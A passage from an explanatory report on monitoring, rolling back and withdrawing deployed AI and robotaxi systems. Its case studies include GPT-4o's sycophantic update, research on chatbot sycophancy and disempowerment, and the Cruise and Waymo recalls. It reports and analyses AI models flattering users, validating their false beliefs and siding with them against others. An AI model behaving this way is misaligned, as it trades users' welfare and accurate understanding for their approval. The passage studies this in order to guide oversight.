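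The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored use over the weekend, while users complained publicly about the model's absurd flattery. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April, it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

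OpenAI responded quickly, in four days, but it had given the update to all its users before the weekend of monitoring began. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had 500 million weekly users.

### A trial that measured only approval

Users' approval of the update conflicted with their welfare, and the A/B test measured only approval, through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side choices and daily visits. Flattery can raise all three, so the fault looked like an improvement. Training had also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, and a trial that uses the same measure as training can't reveal that the measure is a poor guide to welfare. A larger trial wouldn't have helped, because it would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update.

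The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the point about usage figures more harshly when he told the New York Times that, to a corporation, a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user" (quoted in Longreads, 2025).

Approval is still worth measuring. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and people do return to products because the products are useful. But the trial needed at least one measure on which flattery would lower the score. OpenAI could have given both versions a set of bad business plans and counted how often each identified the main flaw, or asked users a few weeks later how the advice had turned out.

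The A/B users liked a version that the public mocked. One possible reason is that the test recorded averages, and a vocal minority can hate something that most people mildly prefer. Another is that people may enjoy praise in one answer but tire of it by the twentieth. The complaints came from people who saw through the flattery, since users who believed it had no reason to complain. A subtler version of the same fault might therefore have lasted beyond the weekend.

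A milder form of the sycophancy survived when OpenAI went back to its late-March update. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. An A/B test or a comparison with the previous version shows only what has changed, so it can't detect a fault that both versions share.

An earlier signal came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages and asked colleagues to look into them. The emails were enthusiastic, so a support desk that sorts mail into complaints and praise would have filed them as praise. OpenAI also had no easy way to tell how common such conversations were. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation,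 but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results looked good, and would take its testers' impressions more seriously. It also planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates.

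Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them. There is better evidence from later releases, though most of it comes from the company. OpenAI reported "significant advances" in minimising sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

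In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 50% of the time, and the updated version 97%. OpenAI chose these conversations to provoke failures, so the first figure doesn't mean that half of ordinary answers were bad. But once the company had a test, it found a good deal to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among six tests for users under 18. It also reports needless refusals, which OpenAI's replay test left out.

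Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI would now hold back a model that users like, because a launch that testers stopped would leave no public trace. The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Some users had complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, and the same conflict returned when OpenAI later retired GPT-4o.

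### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy was still common across the industry in 2026. In March, *Science* published a study of 11 models by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford, which Lee (2026) summarises in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"). Human advisers told people they had acted rightly 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. The researchers also gave the models about 2,000 stories from an online forum whose members had mostly judged the writer to be at fault, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

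The Stanford team then ran experiments with 2,405 people. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, but they also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. OpenAI's A/B test would have counted the greater trust and the keenness to return in the model's favour.

Some newer evidence is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard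 deviations closer together than those who didn't. They seem to have picked up useful information and discounted the flattery.

When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. If users dislike heavy flattery, competition should restrain it to some extent, and the public reaction in April 2025 fits that view.

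These results conflict with the Stanford ones less than they appear to. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the Stanford experiment compared a sycophantic model with one instructed to be the opposite, so it couldn't show that the sycophantic model left people worse off than having no chatbot. On the other hand, dividing money in an experiment is very different from quarrelling with a partner, and nobody in the experiment confided in the chatbot for months. The wording of the question may matter too. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how useful the chatbot had been for a decision they had just made, which may bring out doubts that a thumbs-up button doesn't.

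Where researchers run a test also affects the result. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares answers from models' apps with answers from the interface for software developers, using the same 1,000 prompts for most measures. Researchers who want to test many models usually find the developer interface more convenient, but its answers may differ from those ordinary users get.

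### Searching conversations for problems nobody listed

A sycophancy test can only find sycophancy. To discover other conflicts, a company needs a way to look through real conversations without deciding beforehand what the problem is. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, did this with conversations between users and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude:

1. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025.
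2. A language model removed those in which the answers were mainly factual, leaving 308,210.
3. A language model read each remaining conversation and labelled the values that the answers expressed, such as "transparency", while leaving out private details.
4. The researchers deleted any label that only one or a few conversations shared, and software grouped the rest by similarity.
5. The researchers studied the labels and groups without reading the conversations.

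The result was a list of 3,307 values. "Helpfulness" and "professionalism" each appeared in about 23% of the conversations. The rare labels were more informative for monitoring. "Dominance" and "amorality", for example, were values Anthropic did not want Claude to express. These labels pointed to possible jailbreaks, in which users get round a model's safeguards, and the researchers passed them to the safety teams. The researchers could find "dominance" without defining it as a category before the search.

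But a label shows what an answer expressed, not whether it was good for the user. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it repeated that value about 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy. The method can detect the repetition, but a person still has to decide whether it is a problem.

Later analyses looked for particular kinds of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied disempowerment, meaning conversations that lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy when people asked what they should do. OpenAI's October 2025 report estimated how many users showed signs of distress or attachment.

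| Analysis | Sample | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude conversations, 12–19 December 2025 | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076%; signs that a user had adopted a distorted view in 0.048%; severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 |
| Anthropic | About 38,000 requests for guidance, from 1 million Claude conversations in March and April 2026 | Sycophancy in 9% overall, 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality |
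| OpenAI | ChatGPT users active in a given week, 2025 | Possible heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%; possible psychosis or mania in 0.07%; explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% |

Even these low percentages amount to many conversations and many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.07% of them is 560,000 people.

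Overall rates also don't show which topics have the most problems. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use. A company that tracked only the overall rate could see it fall just because more programmers had signed up.

#### How users rated the conversations

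Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users regretted sending messages that Claude wrote for them ("it wasn't me") scored well below average. Conversations in which users had come to believe in conspiracies or had acted on a false belief still scored above average. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but the ratings may favour conversations whose harm users don't notice. This supports the suspicion that the people GPT-4o misled most were among its satisfied users.

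The ratings cover only conversations that people chose to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker answer. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what the person did next. Their first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

#### What the categories leave open

Rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose that 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags one in 1,000 of the other users. Among a million users, it would flag 630 people correctly and 999 by mistake. An operator who counted every flag as a case would put the rate at 0.16%, more than twice the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

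The estimates also don't show what ChatGPT contributed, since any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This study is more informative than a count of conversations, but it doesn't settle whether heavy use made people lonely or whether they used ChatGPT more because they were already lonely.

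Graders also have to decide what counts as a bad answer. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge answers in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. Some of their disagreement is probably about what good care requires, which a more accurate detector wouldn't resolve. The 38% sycophancy rate for spirituality is open to similar disagreement. Anthropic's grader looked for willingness to push back and to speak frankly regardless of what the person wants to hear. A believer who asks for guidance about prayer might see an affirming answer as ordinary respect, even if the grader would mark it as sycophantic.

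Anthropic worked on relationships first because they produced more sycophantic conversations than spirituality did, though at a lower rate. It found that Claude gave way in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% of the others, and it built training examples around those situations. In tests on difficult past conversations, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because other things had changed too. Still, all four links held in this case.

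### Complaints and incident reports

Like a replay test, conversation analysis misses users' parents, partners and colleagues, and a complaint may be their only way to report a problem. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions a woman whose son had a delusional breakdown. She complained about OpenAI to the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, in March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update. She could see the change in her son, who might never have complained himself.

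Another monitoring channel came about by accident. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly told people caught up in conspiracy theories or distress to email Kashmir Hill, the New York Times journalist. By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine had been hospitalized and three had died. OpenAI had far more evidence than any journalist, but for months it hadn't been looking for this kind of harm.

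Fifty cases can't establish a rate, and they don't show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. Press coverage also brings in more reports, so a rising count may reflect publicity. But a detailed report can show how a harm unfolds over weeks and who else it affects, which a random sample does poorly. It is sensible to use a few similar reports to work out what to look for, then search a random sample to find out how common it is. OpenAI did something like this, but it published its first estimates seven months after the strange emails arrived.

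For this to work, people without an account need to be able to report problems, and the staff who read the reports need to be able to reach those who can change the product. Georgetown Law also asks how OpenAI informed users who had received answers from the April update. A direct notice might have led some of them, or their families, to reconsider advice they had taken and report what had happened.

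### Privacy against monitoring

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, so a company that looks for signs of crisis has to examine some of its users' most private writing. OpenAI now searches conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm, and it can alert a teenager's parents. This may save lives, but it may also lead frightened teenagers to keep quiet. Anthropic found that some people turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, and they would lose the most if monitoring drove them away.

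Companies have tried several ways to ease the conflict. One is Anthropic's method of grouping conversations, which lets researchers see patterns without reading what any one person wrote. It protects privacy well in the sense of secrecy, but less well in the sense of control if people never agreed to the analysis. It also makes rare problems harder to find. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would turn up about seven times in a sample of 700,000, and might be removed by the rule against labels shared by only a few conversations. If researchers find a harm this way, they can't contact the people concerned.

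Another approach is to keep only a little information for a short time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's "safety summaries", brief notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can use in later conversations. A question about medicine doses, for example, may look harmless without a note about what the same person wrote the day before. OpenAI limits the notes to serious risks and deletes them after a time. In its difficult test cases, the notes improved the rate of safe answers about suicide and self-harm by 39%.

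But the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. If a note wrongly describes someone as suicidal, that person might get guarded answers to ordinary questions without knowing why. Extending the method to milder harms, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, would mean keeping notes on many more people for much longer.

Companies can also study conversations that users choose to share. When a user clicks one of Claude's thumbs buttons, the conversation goes to Anthropic, which keeps it for longer than ordinary chats. Sharma and colleagues had to use these conversations to study changes over time. They found that the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. But they couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more open about their troubles, or different people had started giving feedback.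 Deleting ordinary conversations quickly protects users, but here it also prevented Anthropic from telling whether its product was getting worse.

Anthropic has suggested interviewing people some time after they ask Claude for guidance. With their consent, researchers could learn whether the advice turned out well, which ratings and transcripts can't show. People who agree to an interview may be doing better than those who don't, so the company would still need the complaints from worried relatives.

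## Rollback, recall and withdrawal

Monitoring and limited deployment protect people only if the operator can act on the findings. A pilot is safer than a full release mainly because the operator can stop it before more people join. If the operator can't stop it, the small group already using the system is left with it permanently.

A rough formula shows how much speed matters. If a fault harms a fraction *r* of users each day, and *N* people use the system, the number harmed before the operator removes the fault is about

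*r* × *N* × (days to notice + days to decide + days to remove).

Suppose a fault harms one user in 100,000 each day and a pilot has 10,000 users. If the operator takes three weeks to remove the fault, it harms about two people, compared with about 36 over a year if the operator can't remove it. Monitoring shortens the time it takes to notice a fault, and preparation shortens the time it then takes to remove it. This estimate leaves out harm that outlasts the fault, such as money someone lost by following bad advice.

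### Six ways to take a system back

The table lists an operator's options from the mildest to the most severe.

| Means | What must exist beforehand | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions: the operator rewrites the text that steers a model | Instructions the operator can edit during live use, and a quick test of the new wording | Tendencies the model learned in training; answers people have already acted on |
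| Disabled feature | A separate switch, and a system that still works safely without the feature | Effects of earlier use, such as data the feature has already shared |
| Usage limits: fewer users, requests, places or hours | A way to enforce the limits, and a list of users who can't do without the system | Harm to those who remain within the limits |
| Rollback to an earlier version | A stored older version that still works with current data and equipment | Faults that both versions share |
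| Correction of a whole fleet by software | A record of which machine runs which version, and a way to update them all remotely | Incidents while the operator prepares and spreads the correction |
| Full withdrawal | Someone with the power to order it, and a fallback for people who depend on the system | Dependence itself; copies outside the operator's control |

An operator can use several of these in turn, as OpenAI did with changed instructions and then a rollback in April 2025.

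After a rollback, the older version may be unable to read data that the newer one has changed, and it lacks any repairs that engineers have made since. A software correction avoids these problems, but as a new version it may have new faults, so the operator has to choose between releasing it quickly and testing it in stages.

Even stopping a self-driving car needs planning, because a car that stops wherever it is can be a hazard. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars blocked junctions when they stopped at dark traffic lights and waited for remote staff to confirm what they should do. The operator therefore also needs a safe place for the car to go or people who can move it.

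### Cruise and the choice between pulling over and staying still

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many collisions and to stop in place after others. Pulling over clears the road for other vehicles, including ambulances, but stopping in place is safer if somebody may be under the car. The software chose between the two based on details such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

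On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard and steered right but hit her too. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident* reports that it dragged her 20 feet.

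The immediate cause was a technical fault, since nobody at Cruise wanted a car to move in that situation. But designers also have to decide what a car should do when it can't be sure what it has hit, and that is a value judgement. A rule to stay still whenever in doubt would have made this fault much less dangerous, but it would also have led to more blocked roads. City officials complained that summer that robotaxis got in the way of traffic and fire engines, so Cruise had reason to care about keeping roads clear as well as about preventing injuries.

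Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out whether the fault could recur. On 26 October it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It then paused its driverless cars nationwide. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* also mentions two federal investigations. The risk of a repeat during those three weeks was probably small, but Cruise knew this only at the end of the review.

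A larger trial would not reliably have found the fault. By the formula for rare harms, ten million miles of driving would have had a 63% chance of producing at least one such collision at the higher of Cruise's two rates, and a 10% chance at the lower. Because trials can miss faults this rare, the operator has to be able to withdraw the cars if one appears after deployment.

Cruise repaired the software quickly. By 2 November, when it recalled the software in 950 vehicles, it had already installed a correction in its supervised test cars. It reported that a car with the new software would have stayed still on 2 October. The recall was a software update, and no customer had to bring in a car because Cruise or General Motors owned them all.

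Cruise found it harder to regain trust. Its chronology of events lists a report to federal regulators on 3 October but doesn't mention that the report left out the car dragging a pedestrian. The company admitted in 2024 that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December. Regulators who rely on a company's account of an incident can't judge how urgently to withdraw its system if the account omits the worst part.

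### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo has recalled its software several times since late 2025. The dates in its reports show how long each correction took.

| Fault | Cars | Restriction on driving | Software correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | None reported | 5–17 November 2025 |
| Entering floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026, the day of the incident | Still in development in May 2026 |
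| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | April 2026, and again from 19 May | 16–29 June 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | November 2026 | Partial update on 6 November; remedy unfinished in late November |

The school-bus fault came from a conflict between two reasonable rules. Waymo's cars stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and they avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault began with a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved when they should have stayed still, as with Cruise, because their software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

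Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. An internal safety committee decided 38 days later, on 30 October, to send out a correction ahead of schedule, and the last car received it 18 days after that, on 17 November. In that time, the cars received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour but had no collisions. Since the fault came with a new release, returning to the previous one might have stopped it sooner. Waymo does not explain why it chose a correction over a rollback, though the older release presumably lacked other improvements.

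The school district in Austin, Texas, had by then documented 19 cases and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school. It told regulators that five of the cases came after Waymo sent a letter on 5 November assuring it about the updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the correction. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

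*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, described one of the later cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

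That case supports both sides. Waymo can point out that human drivers behaved no better. The school district can reply that the car had no passenger, so keeping it off that street would not have denied anyone a ride at that moment. The case also shows how a correction can work as intended and still leave the danger in place, since the software made the car stop and a person then told it to go.

In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees vehicle recalls, began investigating whether Waymo's correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The correction may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks. If the update cut the rate of incidents by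 two-thirds and the fleet stayed the same size, incidents after the update would outnumber those before it after about 27 weeks. To tell whether the correction helped, regulators need the rate of incidents per encounter with a school bus. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But a car can pass a school bus without receiving a citation, as happened in the first known case.

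### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo responded much faster to a flood. On 20 April 2026 an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where they might meet a flooded fast road, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An operator can impose this kind of restriction quickly because it doesn't have to correct the fault first. Passengers lost some trips in bad weather, which most would probably accept.

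Usage limits of this kind might also have suited the school-bus fault, since the dangerous places and times are predictable. They would have been more disruptive, because parents and commuters want rides at the hours when children go to school. The school district could make requests, but Waymo, which owns the cars, decided how to resolve that conflict.

Waymo found it hardest to fix how its cars handled freeway construction zones. In April 2026 six cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway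 driving again the next day, updated the software in June, and began to return to the freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November because earlier corrective actions had not stopped its cars from entering construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, but was still working on a remedy in late November, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving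 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

Waymo's last software update, on 6 November, was meant to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, and the recall notice dates the final three entries to a few days later (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). However, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a state official dated an incident with three cars to 5 November. If the official is right and this is the same incident, it happened before the update and can't be used to judge it. The recall notice is probably more reliable, since Waymo had no reason to pick a date that makes its own update look ineffective.

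Waymo's supporters could object that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so every trip the company cancels may put someone in a more dangerous car. This is a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but a weaker one against a freeway ban, which removes the cars from one setting where they have repeatedly failed and leaves the city service running. An operator who can restrict a single function has less need to weigh the benefits of the whole system against one fault.

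### OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users protested immediately. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others felt they had lost a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again, and the company soon restored it. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the model and could still run it.

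Altman wrote a few days later that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that suddenly removing models they relied on had been a mistake. He also said it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT while it led them away from their longer-term well-being. These concerns conflict for the same users. Someone whom GPT-4o had helped through a lonely year would see the attachment as evidence of how good the model was, while someone worried about dependence would see it as a reason to act.

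Removing GPT-4o revealed that some users would grieve over its absence. Ordinary monitoring had not shown this, because usage figures look much the same for those users as for people who would barely notice. OpenAI could have found out while disrupting fewer people by taking the model away from a small random share of subscribers for a week, with notice, and asking what they missed. Companies release new versions in steps but often withdraw old ones from everyone at once, although withdrawal can be as disruptive as a release.

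In September 2025 OpenAI restricted GPT-4o without removing it. ChatGPT began to send some emotionally sensitive messages to a different model that the company considered safer, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. Some subscribers objected that OpenAI was overriding a choice they had paid for. This is a usage limit in the sense of the table above. It may well be right for a person in crisis, but it also changed the tone halfway through for a subscriber who was only writing a sad story.

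OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used feedback from people who liked GPT-4o to improve the personality of its newer models. The percentage understates demand, because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 800,000 people.

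OpenAI gave low use, not harm, as its reason for retiring GPT-4o. There was also a case for retiring it to protect users, given its history of flattery and the crises that journalists had documented. If that case influenced the decision, OpenAI should have said so openly and let users respond. Some would have said that they were adults who understood the risk, and Altman had argued for treating adults as adults. The people most dependent on the model had the most to lose from its removal, and two weeks gave them little time to prepare. Interviewing them some months later could show whether they were better off, which can't be determined from their protests or OpenAI's usage figures.

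### Planning corrections in advance

Much of the delay and distress in these cases came from decisions that operators could have made earlier. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, propose that developers of the most capable AI models prepare for withdrawal before release, much as computer security teams prepare for a break-in. Their process has four parts:

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, what will trigger a correction, and who has the authority to order it. It also arranges fallbacks for customers.
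2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff look for anomalies in the model's behaviour and use, and pass serious cases to the person in charge.
3. **Execution.** The developer applies the correction, moves customers to the fallbacks, and informs them and the authorities.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer repairs the model, restores service and looks for the causes.

One of the paper's hypothetical scenarios shows why the first part matters. A company lets users send its model more requests per hour, which makes it practical to run autonomous agents. Journalists then discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers on a list it had drawn up in advance, such as emergency services. Without that list, it would have to either let the campaign continue or restrict emergency services too.

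O'Brien and colleagues expect withdrawal to become harder as people come to depend on a model. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Few customers could have come to rely on either in that time, whereas GPT-4o had been available for more than a year when OpenAI withdrew it. A company that withdraws its product also risks losing customers to a less careful competitor, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may have to support the decision to withdraw.

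They allow both automatic and human triggers. An automatic trigger suits a fault that spreads faster than people can meet to discuss it, and makes it harder for managers to put off an unwelcome decision. People are still needed for problems that no threshold anticipated. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up, repeats that corrections need thresholds set in advance, and continuous logging and monitoring. For the school buses, the threshold might have been three confirmed cases in a month, after which Waymo would have kept its cars away from bus routes at school hours until engineers had found the cause. Waymo would have reached that threshold well before 30 October if even a few of the 12 citations came early.

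The proposal does not fully cover value conflicts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote it for catastrophic risks, where almost everyone would want the company to act once it knew the facts. In their process, the company mainly informs customers about a correction. GPT-4o's users disputed whether its removal was a correction. A plan for such cases also has to specify how much notice people get, how they can object, and what help is available to those who take the loss badly.

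### Why published weights cannot be recalled

O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly published models from their proposal because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for such models. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't shut it off, log how people use it or update it. The developer can delete the file from its own site and publish a better version, but nobody has to adopt it. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

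Even a carefully limited release can become permanent if one recipient shares the model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. Within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. Meta could ask websites to take the copies down but couldn't retrieve those that people had already downloaded.

Withdrawing an open model can still have some effect, because many people use them through hosting companies, which can remove a model or switch to a corrected version. Casual users tend to accept the change. The people most likely to keep an old copy are those with a particular reason to want it, including anyone who means harm.

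Some people have good reasons to want a model that its developer cannot withdraw or change. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, subscribers who missed the model could have kept using it, and a clinic or school that had tested it could have been sure it would not change overnight. The developer's ability to correct a harm conflicts with the user's independence from the developer, and publishing the weights permanently settles this value conflict in the user's favour.

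The developer of an open model therefore has to do work before publication that it could otherwise leave until later. It can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can still monitor, limit and withdraw it, and publish the weights only if that stage goes well. Hosted use can't show what people will do once they can retrain the model, so the developer has to test that separately. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

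A developer can also publish smaller versions first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, when it released four sizes over nine months and looked for misuse between releases. The pauses gave it chances to hold back the larger models, but it could not recall the sizes it had already released. A smaller model may also be too limited to cause the conflict that a larger one will. For example, users were unlikely to become romantically attached to the smallest GPT-2.

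## Revising the system and deciding when to widen its use

Withdrawing a system stops the harm but doesn't resolve the conflict that caused it. The operator still has to decide what to change and what evidence would justify giving the changed system to more people.

### Five responses to a value conflict

Van de Poel lists four ways to deal with a conflict between two values in a design. Google's eye-screening model in the Thai clinics can illustrate all four. Its strict standard for photographs protected patients from a false all-clear but meant that many had to go to another clinic.

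One response is to put both values on a common scale and look for the best total, as in a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose that, for every 1,000 patients, a strict standard sends 210 to another clinic and misses two cases of serious disease, while a looser one sends 100 and misses five. The looser standard saves 110 journeys but misses three more cases, so it is the better choice only if a missed case is less bad than about 37 journeys. Someone has to decide how many journeys are as bad as one missed case, and a patient who may go blind might not accept any number.

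A team that can't agree on an exchange rate can instead set a minimum acceptable level for each value, which van de Poel calls satisficing. If the clinics accept at most four missed cases and 150 journeys per 1,000 patients, both standards fail, and the team has to find one in between or relax a limit. Minimums are easier to explain to the public than exchange rates, but a team has little reason to do better once it has met them.

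Respecification keeps the value but changes the requirement that represents it. Google's researchers did this when they had specialists review unreadable photographs instead of sending every such patient to another clinic. But a team under pressure can weaken a value until the system satisfies it, so the people who care about the value should judge whether the new requirement still respects it.

Van de Poel's last response is innovation, which means looking for a new design in which the values no longer compete. A camera could warn the nurse at once that a picture is too dark, or the model could run on a computer in the clinic so that the nurse doesn't have to upload pictures. Innovation takes time, though, and a new design may bring new conflicts.

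A fifth response is to abandon the system, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. This makes sense when no version meets the minimums, or when people object to having such a system at all, as the city's Participation Council did.

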